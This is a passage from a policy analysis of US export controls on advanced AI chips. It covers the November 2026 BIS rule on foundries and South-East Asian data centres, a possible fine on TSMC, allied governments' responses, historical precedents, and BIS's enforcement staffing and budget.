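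The gap may have done less damage than Warren feared. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. They had good reason to, since TSMC was already facing a possible $1 billion fine over Sophgo. Moolenaar also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion that resulted from foundries ignoring the rule, which suggests he didn't know of a case. But the foundries' good behaviour is weak evidence that the damage was small, because a successful front company would look like an ordinary customer to everyone.

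### What the Remote Access Rule changed for foundries

Moolenaar had proposed that BIS either issue guidance that the worldwide licence requirement still applied to foundries, or add a new requirement to section 744.23 of the EAR and formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2026 BIS adopted the second proposal as part of a rule that mostly concerns data centres.

If the designer of a 3A090.a chip is neither approved nor authorised, a foundry or packaging firm now needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere outside the United States (National Law Review, 2026). Either the Singapore company in the earlier example would need BIS's approval or TSMC would need a licence, even if the dies only went to a packaging plant in Taiwan.

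BIS also limited the use of transistor counts. A foundry can no longer overcome the presumption with its own attestation, or an approved packaging firm's, if the designer is in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or anywhere in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The same applies if the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in any of these places, so a foundry has to check both locations.

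*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a South Korean trade newspaper report, explains the change as an attempt to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in South-East Asia. These companies could split a design into chips below the transistor limit and have foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make them. The change also affects legitimate small designers without approved status, because they were the main users of the transistor count. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are South Korean, and they may lose business.

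The table shows how the main groups of designers stand since 19 November 2026.

| Designer | Approved or authorised? | Can a transistor count overcome the presumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and others on BIS's list | Approved | Yes, but rarely needed |
| Unlisted company with headquarters in Taiwan, Japan or Germany and no Chinese parent | Can be authorised if it agrees to the reports | Yes |
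| Singaporean, Malaysian, Indonesian, Thai or Brazilian company | Only if BIS approves it | No |
| Chinese company | Neither | No |
| Taiwanese or Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese group | Neither | No |

Israel has many chip designers but is outside the country groups whose companies can be authorised. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli designers of advanced chips will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. An Israeli start-up that designs an AI processor can apply for approval, but in the meantime TSMC needs a licence even to send the start-up the chips it designed. Nvidia and Intel also design chips in Israel, presumably under their own approved status, so most of the burden falls on smaller firms.

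According to the rule's summary, foreign foundries must also perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including checking for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This could cover more companies than the test of where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, a Chinese investor with a 30 percent stake might control a chip designer without being its parent, and the foundry should now at least ask about that stake.

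### The shipment holds of November 2026

BIS released the rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to WilmerHale, shipments already on their way could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. But foundries had very little time to re-check the customers for other shipments.

TSMC and Samsung told Chinese customers that the pauses would last while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report that Asianet Newsable summarises. In its only public response, an email to Reuters on 20 November, TSMC said it knew about the new regulations and "will comply" with them as applicable. It declined to comment on what it called market rumours.

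Two people familiar with TSMC's guidance told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Chinese designers can generally order only chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, even on the older processes still open to them. They said TSMC also wants to know more about each customer's locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. If TSMC had asked Sophgo the same questions in 2023, it would have had a better chance of noticing that someone else would package the dies.

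The rule closed a route that Chinese AI companies were using. A source told Reuters that some of them still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, although Reuters could not verify how those orders worked. Before the change, TSMC could check a Chinese design's computing power and other features and decide that it fell outside the controls, but now TSMC has to presume that the chip is an AI chip.

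The rule also hurts phone makers. TSMC makes processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Xiaomi says its XRING O1 phone processor has 19 billion transistors, which would have put it well under the old limit. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) explains that a phone chip can now need a licence because the rule is based on a chip's technical features as well as its use.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes the presumption at 16 and 14 nanometres as new, though it dates from January 2025, and this makes the rule sound broader than it is. A Japanese designer of car chips can still rely on a transistor count, but a Singaporean designer of the same chip can't. The reported holds on designers outside China may therefore last only until TSMC has checked who owns them. For start-ups in the five added countries, the problem will continue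 until BIS approves them or grants licences.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and can change it afterwards, but foundries have to obey it in the meantime. The timing is awkward for designers in allied countries, because the date BIS set in April for approval applications comes nearly three weeks before the comment period ends.

BIS may not fully support the rule. BIS (2026) announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. One compromise would be to let Chinese and South-East Asian designers use a transistor count again, with a limit of about 20 billion, for chips that have no connection for high-bandwidth memory. Most phone and car chips would qualify. So would some small AI chips, but without fast memory they would be much less useful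 for training large models. The foundry could check for the connection in the layout file instead of trusting the customer.

### How fixed duties affect penalties

Fixed duties make it easier for BIS to prove a violation. For Sophgo's orders, BIS has to establish how powerful the die was, and it may have to argue about what TSMC knew. If a foundry ships a similar die for a Chinese designer today, BIS can rely on the manufacturing process, where the designer is headquartered and the lack of a licence. The foundry can't defend itself by citing a low declared clock speed. It would also struggle to argue that it didn't know the chip was controlled, because the rule required it to presume so.

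This makes some harmless shipments illegal. A foundry that sends an ordinary phone processor to a Chinese designer without a licence breaks the rule even if the chip is far too weak for AI training. BIS would have little reason to seek a large fine, since under its guidelines the penalty depends partly on how much harm the violation did.

The paperwork requirements also create new violations, such as attesting to a false transistor count or failing to file a report. A missing report has no sale price, so BIS could probably demand at most the fixed sum of $374,474 for it. A company of TSMC's size faces a greater risk if its own forms show that staff noticed a warning sign and shipped anyway, because BIS could then treat the case as egregious and seek up to twice the value of the order.

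The same records give a careful foundry a defence. Suppose a Taiwanese designer passes vetting with forged ownership papers that hide its Chinese parent. The designer never qualified as authorised, so the foundry needed a licence and probably committed a civil violation by shipping without one. But the foundry can produce the vetting form, the forged papers and its reports to BIS. If BIS received the designer's name and order sizes every quarter and raised no concerns, it would have trouble calling the foundry reckless. A warning, or a fine no larger than the foundry's profit, would be appropriate.

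BIS has not promised that a foundry with complete paperwork will escape a fine. Foundries must keep checking even approved and authorised designers, and BIS describes the questions on the form as important but not exhaustive. BIS could make the standard clearer by publishing examples of checks that would normally lead to a warning instead of a fine, while keeping the option to fine.

The new duties don't apply to the dies TSMC shipped to Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, but BIS's reasons for introducing them could help TSMC negotiate a smaller penalty. BIS admitted in January 2025 that its earlier red flags and guidance had "not fully ensured" that foundries could tell which chips were controlled. This admission would help TSMC less if the Huawei die had more than 50 billion transistors, because the earlier red flag would then have applied to it.

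## Effects on relations with Taiwan and other allies

A US fine on TSMC would punish a Taiwanese company, under American law, for chips it made in Taiwan. Lawyers call this an extraterritorial penalty. BIS bases its authority on the American technology in TSMC's factories, but it couldn't readily enforce the fine in a Taiwanese court, because courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. TSMC would pay because it needs American machines and owns factories in Arizona, where American courts have jurisdiction.

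TSMC's shareholders would bear the cost of a fine, and foreign investors, many of them American, own roughly 70 percent of the company. The Taiwanese government's National Development Fund owns about 6.4 percent, so its share of a $250 million fine would be around $16 million. The political damage could be greater, because TSMC is by far Taiwan's most valuable company and people there call it the "sacred mountain" that protects the country.

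Taiwan is not formally an American ally. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has no official diplomatic relations with it. Taiwan still relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, so it is unlikely to openly defy the United States over a fine. But the US government also needs Taiwan's cooperation. It wants TSMC to build more factories in the United States, and it depends on Taiwanese prosecutors and customs officers to collect evidence and stop shipments that American agents never see.

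### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan's government has not publicly retaliated over the fine that Reuters reported in April 2025. In June 2025, it moved closer to US policy by adding Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, so Taiwanese companies now need a permit to supply them. Liu (2025), in *Taiwan puts companies behind China’s AI ambitions on export control list*, reports that experts considered the step largely symbolic because US restrictions already covered both companies. Min-yen Chiang, of a government-funded think tank in Taipei, told Liu that only the United States had publicly listed the two companies before.

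Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, said the listing was not a direct response to the TSMC dies in Huawei's products, but called their discovery a "wake-up call" for TSMC and the government. The investigation may well have pushed Taiwan towards tighter controls, but Taiwan was also negotiating over American tariffs at the time, so it is hard to say how much the threat of a fine contributed.

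The listing would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because a permit rule for Huawei works only if the exporter knows that Huawei is the buyer. By June 2026, Taiwanese officials were considering a control that would cover every customer in China, according to 이. Such a control would have applied to Sophgo regardless of who eventually received the dies.

The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal* reports that Taiwan will add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled list, after which sending restricted AI hardware to China will be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed the plan on 12 October 2026, when Taiwan did not yet treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. He attributed the change partly to commitments in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Taiwan and the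 United States signed in 2026, but would not say when the new controls would take effect.

The maximum penalty under Taiwan's new law is five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The fine is about a third of the price of one server in the Earthmade smuggling case. The threat of prison could deter a broker, but the fine is too small to deter a foundry. The law could therefore replace some American prosecutions of smugglers in Taiwan, but not a BIS penalty on TSMC.

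Taiwanese prosecutors are already pursuing smugglers under existing laws. The Insider's *Тайвань сделает уголовным преступлением вывоз ИИ-чипов в Китай вслед за ограничениями США* describes the first case, which became public in May 2026. Prosecutors allege that three suspects sent at least one shipment of Super Micro servers to China through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized about 50 more servers that the suspects allegedly planned to export with forged documents. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators also raided Super Micro's Taipei offices and that prosecutors indicted nine people. Smugglers who file truthful papers might be much harder to charge under these laws, and Taiwan's plan to make exporting AI chips to China a crime would allow prosecutors to charge them.

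As Taiwan matches US controls, 이 expects closer supervision to burden companies such as Gigabyte and Asus, which build servers around Nvidia's chips. After the 2025 listing, China's foreign ministry accused Taiwan's ruling party of kneeling before the United States at the island's expense.

### TSMC's factories and the tariff deal

In March 2025, a month before the report of a possible fine, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. A fine of $1 billion would be about 0.6 percent of that, so TSMC could still afford to build the factories. But it could slow construction in protest, or Taiwan's government could encourage it to.

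The trade deal makes that threat less credible. President Trump announced a 32 percent tariff on Taiwanese goods in April 2025, later lowered it to 20 percent, and agreed to 15 percent in the 2026 deal. In return, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government promised credit guarantees for another $250 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the companies' $250 billion includes the $100 billion that TSMC had added in 2025.

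While a Taiwanese company is building an American chip factory, the deal also lets it import chips equal to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the special semiconductor tariffs. If TSMC slowed its work in Arizona, it would risk losing part of that allowance and annoying customers who want American-made chips.

The US government can't easily use TSMC's Arizona factories as leverage either. It could hold back part of the company's $6.6 billion grant, but that would delay production it wants. As TSMC builds more in Arizona, American courts have more property to seize if the company refuses to pay a fine, but more American jobs also depend on the company, which gives politicians a reason to be lenient.

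The long wait for a decision in TSMC's case is weak evidence that the company's investment has won it leniency. About 26 months have passed since the press first reported the investigation in October 2024. Applied Materials waited about 27 months between the first press report of its investigation, in November 2023, and its settlement, and it still paid the legal maximum.

### The patent case against TSMC

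A patent dispute in 2026 again tested whether American officials would spare TSMC because of its importance. The US International Trade Commission (ITC) can block imports that infringe American patents, but it must first consider the effect on the public, including consumers and competition in the United States. The president then has 60 days to overrule it on policy grounds. The Obama administration did this in 2013 after Samsung won a ban on imports of older iPhones.

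The case concerned chips that TSMC makes on its 7-nanometre and more advanced processes. James (2026) notes in *Republican lawmakers urge federal agency to block imports of infringing TSMC chips* that the five patents came from United Microelectronics Corporation, another Taiwanese foundry. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US lawmakers push ITC to enforce patent case involving TSMC* that Republicans in Congress wanted stronger exclusion orders, the ITC's import bans. TSMC replied that it complies with local laws.

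Weld (2026), in *Licensing Co., TSMC Settle ITC Chip Patent Case*, reported on 4 September that TSMC had settled with Longitude Licensing, which had asked the ITC for an import ban. This was probably the case the lawmakers wrote about. If so, the ITC never had to choose between enforcing the patents and protecting the supply of chips.

The lawmakers' letter shows that some Republicans were willing to risk disrupting TSMC's sales to enforce the law. The settlement is less informative. A company certain of official protection would have had little reason to settle, but companies often settle patent cases just to avoid the expense. A patent owner's claim also differs from a BIS penalty, because BIS can fine TSMC without blocking any chips.

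### Licences for countries where intermediaries operate

The US government has put pressure on whole countries over the resale of chips to China. The Remote Access Rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to transfers within each country as well as shipments to it. The National Law Review lists what BIS will consider in each application, including how well the country's export controls work and how closely it coordinates enforcement with BIS. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what Malaysia's government does.

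Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that, under the rule, the Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as restrictions on their exports to the United States. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

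The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gets better terms, although American officials have long worried about diversion there too. BIS presumes it will approve licences for the UAE, and Holland & Knight notes an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. A separate rule in July 2026 had already given the country favourable treatment. In 2025, the UAE had agreed to finance American data centres and to bring its security rules closer to those of the United States.

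The table compares buyers without Chinese owners or large Chinese tenants.

| Buyer | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| American cloud company operating in Malaysia | No country licence if the exporter files monthly reports |
| Malaysian, Singaporean, Indonesian, Thai or Brazilian company in its home country | Licence, which BIS considers case by case |
| Preapproved company in the UAE | Exception for qualifying transactions |
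| Other company in the UAE | Licence, with a presumption of approval |
| Saudi company in Saudi Arabia | Licence, with a presumption of approval |

Singapore might reasonably object that its companies face a harder test than Saudi ones. Local data-centre operators may also resent the exemption for American competitors. The exporter must report each exempt transaction by the first business day of the following month, naming the parties, their ultimate parents, and the type and number of chips. This requires a lot of paperwork but is much quicker than waiting for a licence.

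The rule affected companies almost at once. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told server makers to hold orders for the four South-East Asian countries while it worked out how to comply. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. The Thaiger reports that this period had started but the data centres had no clear instructions on how to apply.

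### How the five governments have responded

None of the five governments has refused to cooperate. Malaysia perhaps has the most to lose, but its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November, "We will comply." The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate by CIMB, a Malaysian bank, that the rule could reduce the country's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The estimate assumes that data centres are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. Malaysia's economy has recently been growing at around 5 percent a year, so the loss would be modest for the country, though serious for data centre operators.

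Malaysia had tightened controls before the rule. In July 2025, it began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, according to Mondaq's *Post-Recission*. In a letter, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) credited Malaysian officials with cracking down to keep their country's access to advanced chips, but still called Malaysia a high-risk transshipment point.

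The permit covers chips that leave Malaysia, so it doesn't give officials a list of those that arrive. In December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the US government for the names so that customs officers could monitor whether the buyers later shipped the hardware elsewhere. Even if Malaysia is willing to enforce American restrictions, it can't do so very well without that information. Lowy Institute's *Thailand's semiconductor plan has a Washington problem* says that South-East Asian countries more generally have lacked the institutions to enforce complex controls.

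Singapore has asked for "trusted access" to chips for legitimate companies. Two of its ministries said in a joint statement, quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' export controls. But Singaporean officials complain that the United States has not helped them enough.

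The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* quotes Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, as saying that Singapore learned of BIS's interest only around June, when the agency asked to inspect servers. The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* reports the home affairs ministry's statement that the Justice Department and FBI did little to help despite repeated requests. Teo acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, but a country that faces a licence requirement partly because of poor coordination can fairly object when American agencies don't share evidence.

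Indonesia has defended its conduct more openly. In The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026), Meutya Hafid, the communications and digital minister, said the country was a friend of the United States but nonaligned, and that its chip trade followed international law. *Jawa Pos*'s *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026) reported that by 27 November Hafid was asking data-centre operators to check who their customers were and what they used the computing power for. Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that the United States had offered to cooperate on secure AI exports.

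The FBI has also asked Indonesian police to investigate suspected smuggling by Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* cites a Straits Times report that officers searched the company's local office and found server racks but no graphics processors. But the police said they had not yet carried out any searches. American investigators can't resolve this contradiction on their own because they have no authority to search a building in Jakarta.

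Thailand, a US treaty ally, promised to act against data centres that re-export high-end chips, but its vice minister for commerce warned that new projects might not be finished without American approval. Brazil came closest to resisting the US rule. Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that the government was considering challenging it but had not decided, and that officials recognised how much control the United States has over the supply of these chips.

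China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and an extraterritorial use of law, according to Veja's *O recado da China sobre nova restrição ao acesso a chips americanos*. That argument may appeal to the governments of Indonesia and Brazil, but China can't yet offer them a full substitute for Nvidia's chips. For now, they may be cooperating more because they depend on those chips than because they agree with American policy.

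### What allies did after earlier penalties

The fear that penalties drive allies away has some basis. In 1982, President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made using American technology. The British, French, West German and Italian governments supported their companies in carrying out the contracts. The United States responded with denial orders against several of the companies, including Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company. Reagan dropped the restrictions that November. The Europeans had never agreed to the ban and wanted the gas, so penalizing their companies turned the policy disagreement into a dispute over sovereignty.

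Japan reacted very differently in 1987, when it emerged that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales broke Japan's own law as well as export controls that Western countries had agreed on. The US Senate voted to ban all Toshiba products. Japan prosecuted the company and two employees, temporarily barred it from exporting to communist countries, and raised the maximum prison sentence for such violations from three years to five. Congress later settled for narrower sanctions after American companies that used Toshiba's parts lobbied against a full ban.

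The French bank BNP Paribas is a harder test, because France had no equivalent ban on much of the business involved. In June 2014 the bank pleaded guilty to moving money through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, more than its profit for 2013. The maximum likely fine on TSMC, $1 billion, would be less than 3 percent of its 2024 profit.

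France's president, François Hollande, had asked President Obama to intervene, and the French foreign minister had warned that an unfair fine could harm trade talks between the European Union and the United States. Obama refused to interfere in the prosecution, but the next round of trade talks still went ahead in July. At the end of that month, France and the rest of the EU joined the United States in imposing major sanctions on Russia. The fine clearly didn't prevent France from cooperating, though France had its own reasons to support the sanctions.

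In the longer term, France tried to take over some of these cases. In 2016, after the BNP Paribas case and a large American bribery penalty on the engineering company Alstom, it created an anti-corruption agency and let prosecutors settle with companies. France had received nothing from the BNP Paribas penalty, but when Société Générale settled a bribery case in 2018, the United States credited half of the $585 million criminal penalty to France. In a 2020 case over bribery and American arms export rules, Airbus paid about €3.6 billion, of which France received €2.1 billion.

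An ally can usually take a share of a penalty only when its own law forbids the same conduct. Later in 2018, Société Générale paid another $1.34 billion over transactions that broke American sanctions, mainly on Cuba. France had no matching offence for trade with Cuba, and all of the money went to American authorities.

These cases suggest that an ally is more likely to accept a penalty if it agrees with the rule being enforced. Taiwan has listed Huawei and plans to make AI chip smuggling a crime, so it looks more like Japan in 1987 than like Europe in 1982. The smaller penalties that the German companies Bosch and Exyte paid BIS in 2026 also provide some support, since neither settlement seems to have caused a public dispute with Berlin. Repeated penalties could still make companies look for suppliers outside American jurisdiction, but that would take years to show up.

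### Whether leniency makes controls look negotiable

Foreign governments already know that the United States bargains over export controls. It suspended the Affiliates Rule in a truce with China, gave the UAE special terms, and used a trade deal to get Taiwan to promise matching controls. They would learn little new about future access to chips from another concession to TSMC.

Forgiving a past violation could make enforcement look selective to other allies and their companies. Bosch paid a fine of about half the value of its sales to Huawei, even though it had reported itself. If TSMC paid no fine over dies worth an estimated $500 million, Germany could reasonably conclude that BIS fines companies only when offending them carries little risk. Samsung might conclude that building factories in Texas offers some protection from fines.

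The Toshiba case suggests that leniency is not always harmful. Congress softened its sanctions only after the threat of them had led Japan to change its law, and Japan kept the change. The threat of a fine against TSMC may have had some of the same effect on Taiwan, but Taiwan's new criminal controls have no start date. If BIS closed the TSMC case before they took effect, it would lose whatever influence the threat still gives it.

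The reasons BIS gives may therefore matter as much as the amount. If BIS explained that it had imposed a small fine because the foundry performed careful checks and received forged answers, other companies would learn that such checks can reduce a penalty. Without that explanation, they could conclude that the fine was small because the foundry had announced a new factory at the same time. BIS could avoid that by publishing the facts that reduced the penalty, as it normally does when it settles.

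### Limiting the damage

The easiest way to limit the damage is to warn the ally's government before announcing a penalty. Taiwan's financial regulators could then prepare for a fall in TSMC's share price, and its ministers would not learn the facts from the press. The United States has not always given timely notice. On 18 November, the day before the Remote Access Rule took effect, Malaysia was still waiting for Washington to communicate the requirements officially before notifying 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Advance notice also gives an ally time to lobby, as Hollande did, so BIS should settle the facts and the approximate size of the penalty before giving it.

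BIS could also suspend part of the fine on condition that TSMC spends the money on better checks. For example, it might suspend $50 million of a $250 million penalty to pay for auditing old orders and verifying who owns TSMC's customers. Taiwan could present this as an investment in a Taiwanese company, and the checks would be more useful to BIS than the cash. Spending on factories in Arizona should not count, because it does nothing to stop diversion and counting it would let a rich foundry buy its way out of a violation.

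A parallel case in Taiwan would look fairer, but it probably couldn't cover TSMC's shipments to Sophgo, because Taiwan can't punish past sales under a criminal law that isn't yet in force. In future cases, the maximum fine of about $92,500 would offset almost none of an American penalty. Taiwan would need to raise that limit, perhaps by linking it to the value of the shipment as US law does, before it could share large cases as France has. It can already help by investigating anyone in Taiwan who forged documents or lied to TSMC on behalf of a hidden buyer.

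The last option is to act against the buyers before fining the foundry. It would answer the obvious Taiwanese complaint that TSMC might pay hundreds of millions of dollars while Sophgo and Huawei pay nothing for the same diversion. But if BIS waited for a successful case against Huawei, the time limit for penalizing TSMC over its earliest shipments could expire in January 2028.

BIS could instead announce the two actions together. A settlement with TSMC could require the company to hand over its records on Sophgo, and BIS could cite them in a charging letter against Sophgo published the same day. Sophgo would probably ignore the letter, but Taiwan would see the US government formally accuse the company that allegedly deceived TSMC. On the resale route, American agencies could begin by giving Singapore the evidence it has requested, since only Singapore can arrest people there.

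## Whether BIS can detect diversion and enforce penalties

BIS has 299 enforcement positions to cover American exports of every kind. The unit that would trace chips through a shell company from Singapore to Shenzhen also investigates shipments of guns to Haiti and aircraft parts to Russia. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told a House committee on 14 July that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle".

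### Staff and money

The enforcement unit had $122 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and 25 officers stationed abroad. End-use checks are visits to see whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, and officers posted abroad did about 88 percent of them. If there were 25 such officers that year too, they averaged about 65 checks each, or more than one a week. All but 54 checks took place after the goods had shipped.

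AI chips are only a small part of this work. The report's list of people and companies sentenced that year is mostly about firearms, aircraft parts and electronics for Russia. Two sentences are sealed, and none of the others was for smuggling AI chips. The closest cases are Cadence's and that of a defendant sentenced to four months in prison for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed Chinese company.

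For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for $450 million for BIS, $215 million more than the year before. Enforcement would get $301 million, up 147 percent, and grow to 669 positions, with 65 officers abroad. Together, Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* and Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) list the 370 new positions as 290 agents, 57 analysts and 23 support staff. The full request would roughly double the unit, but Kessler thinks it should be "orders of magnitude larger".

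Congress has not yet passed the budget. The table compares its progress with the previous year's.

| Stage | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | $303 million | $450 million |
| House committee | $303 million | $450 million |
| Senate committee | $211 million | $414 million (draft) |
| Final law | $235 million | None yet |

BIS asked for $112 million more for 2026 than it got in 2025, and Congress gave it $44 million of that increase. These figures come from Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025), and from the House Appropriations Committee.

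This year the two chambers are much closer. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* grants the full request, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed 92 percent of it in a draft dated 12 November. BIS will probably get a large increase if Congress passes a normal budget. But a stopgap law keeps agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). If Congress keeps extending that law, BIS will have to enforce the Remote Access Rule at 2026 funding levels.

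BIS also lacks some of the skills it needs. According to Medill on the Hill, Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, blamed the agency's staffing gaps on layoffs and restructuring at a House hearing in November 2025. He urged Congress to help BIS hire Mandarin speakers, technical experts and people with intelligence experience. The budget request includes 38 positions for engineers and technical experts, who could testify about matters such as the Huawei die's performance. New agents need training and security clearances before they can do much, so money approved this winter would add little capacity before 2028.

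The request does much less for licensing. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, and the November rule will add many more from foundries and from data centres in South-East Asia. Mondaq found nothing in the request about clearing the existing backlog. If delays grow, they will hurt lawful customers and give foundries more reason to look for orders they can ship without a licence.

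### How diversions come to light

TechInsights, not BIS, found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor, by buying a Huawei card and taking it apart. A teardown is a good way to catch diversion on the foundry route, because a new Huawei product should not contain a TSMC die. It is much less useful on the resale route, because taking apart an H200 from a Chinese data centre would show that it is a genuine Nvidia chip but not whether it arrived with a licence.

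Customs records show a shipment's declared contents, sender and destination, which can help agents spot a new company that suddenly exports servers. But American customs officers do not see dies that travel from Taiwan to China, and a customs entry would not identify a die's design. Smugglers on the resale route can also lie on the form, as the Gatekeeper network allegedly did when it labelled AI chips as adapters.

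Insiders can reveal diversion that doesn't show up on customs forms. The Toshiba Machine affair began in 1985, when a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale wrote to the Paris committee that coordinated Western export controls. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first believed its denials. News reports have also prompted investigations. After Reuters reported in 2012 that ZTE had sold American equipment to Iran, the Commerce Department opened the investigation that led to the 2017 settlement.

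The share of cases that began outside government is hard to calculate because agencies rarely explain how they got their first lead. The table sorts 16 prominent cases, including the six smuggling prosecutions.

| How the case came to light | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside firm's teardown | Sophgo | 1 |
| Seller's own review or disclosure | PowerAIR, Bosch, Exyte, GlobalFoundries | 4 |
| Journalists | ZTE | 1 |
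| Government monitoring, by the government's account | Megaspeed | 1 |
| Unclear from official announcements | Applied Materials, Cadence, Seagate, six smuggling prosecutions | 9 |

Six of the seven cases with a known origin began outside government. That fraction overstates the true share, because companies that report themselves want the credit, while agents protect their informants and methods. The origins of the other nine cases are unknown, so the share across all 16 could be anywhere from 38 to 94 percent. BIS clearly relies heavily on companies and outsiders, though the exact extent is unknown.

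Once agents know about a scheme, they can often stop part of it. In the Florida case, CBS News' *Justice Department charges 4 men in U.S* reports that about 400 Nvidia A100 chips reached China in two shipments and that law enforcement disrupted two more. The case doesn't show how many other networks remain undetected.

### The work behind each kind of case

A case against a foundry involves one company with good records. TSMC has the invoices, layout files, customer declarations and staff emails that BIS would need, and it can earn a lower penalty by handing them over. TSMC's lawyers do much of the searching, at the company's expense. BIS still needs engineers to assess the die and lawyers to argue about what TSMC knew, but it doesn't have to find the defendant or persuade a foreign police force to raid an office.

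A buyer network can involve a broker in California, a shell company in Singapore, a warehouse in Malaysia and a customer in China. Investigators have to establish who controls each company, follow payments through several banks and translate messages. They also need foreign governments to search premises, seize phones and question people. Some suspects will be out of reach, and anyone who learns of the investigation can move the goods or delete the evidence.

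Buyer cases can be faster than foundry cases, though. Alan Hao Hsu, a defendant in Operation Gatekeeper, began buying chips in October 2024 and had pleaded guilty by the end of 2025. The TSMC investigation also became public in October 2024 and still has no announced result. Hsu was in Texas, where agents could arrest him, and the money came through American banks. A negotiation with a rich company can take years, especially if both sides want to avoid a court ruling.

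BIS will usually collect far more in fines from a foundry than from a network for the same amount of work, but investigating a network may do more to stop the next shipment. If officials judge agents by the fines they bring in, agents will have a reason to neglect networks.

### How long the Megaspeed case took

Megaspeed shows how slow a buyer case can be, even when the company has an office, a known chief executive and a cooperative host government. A Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm set up the Singapore unit that became Megaspeed in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that "proactive monitoring" first led them to suspect the company in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.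 If so, the government noticed Megaspeed well before The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors.

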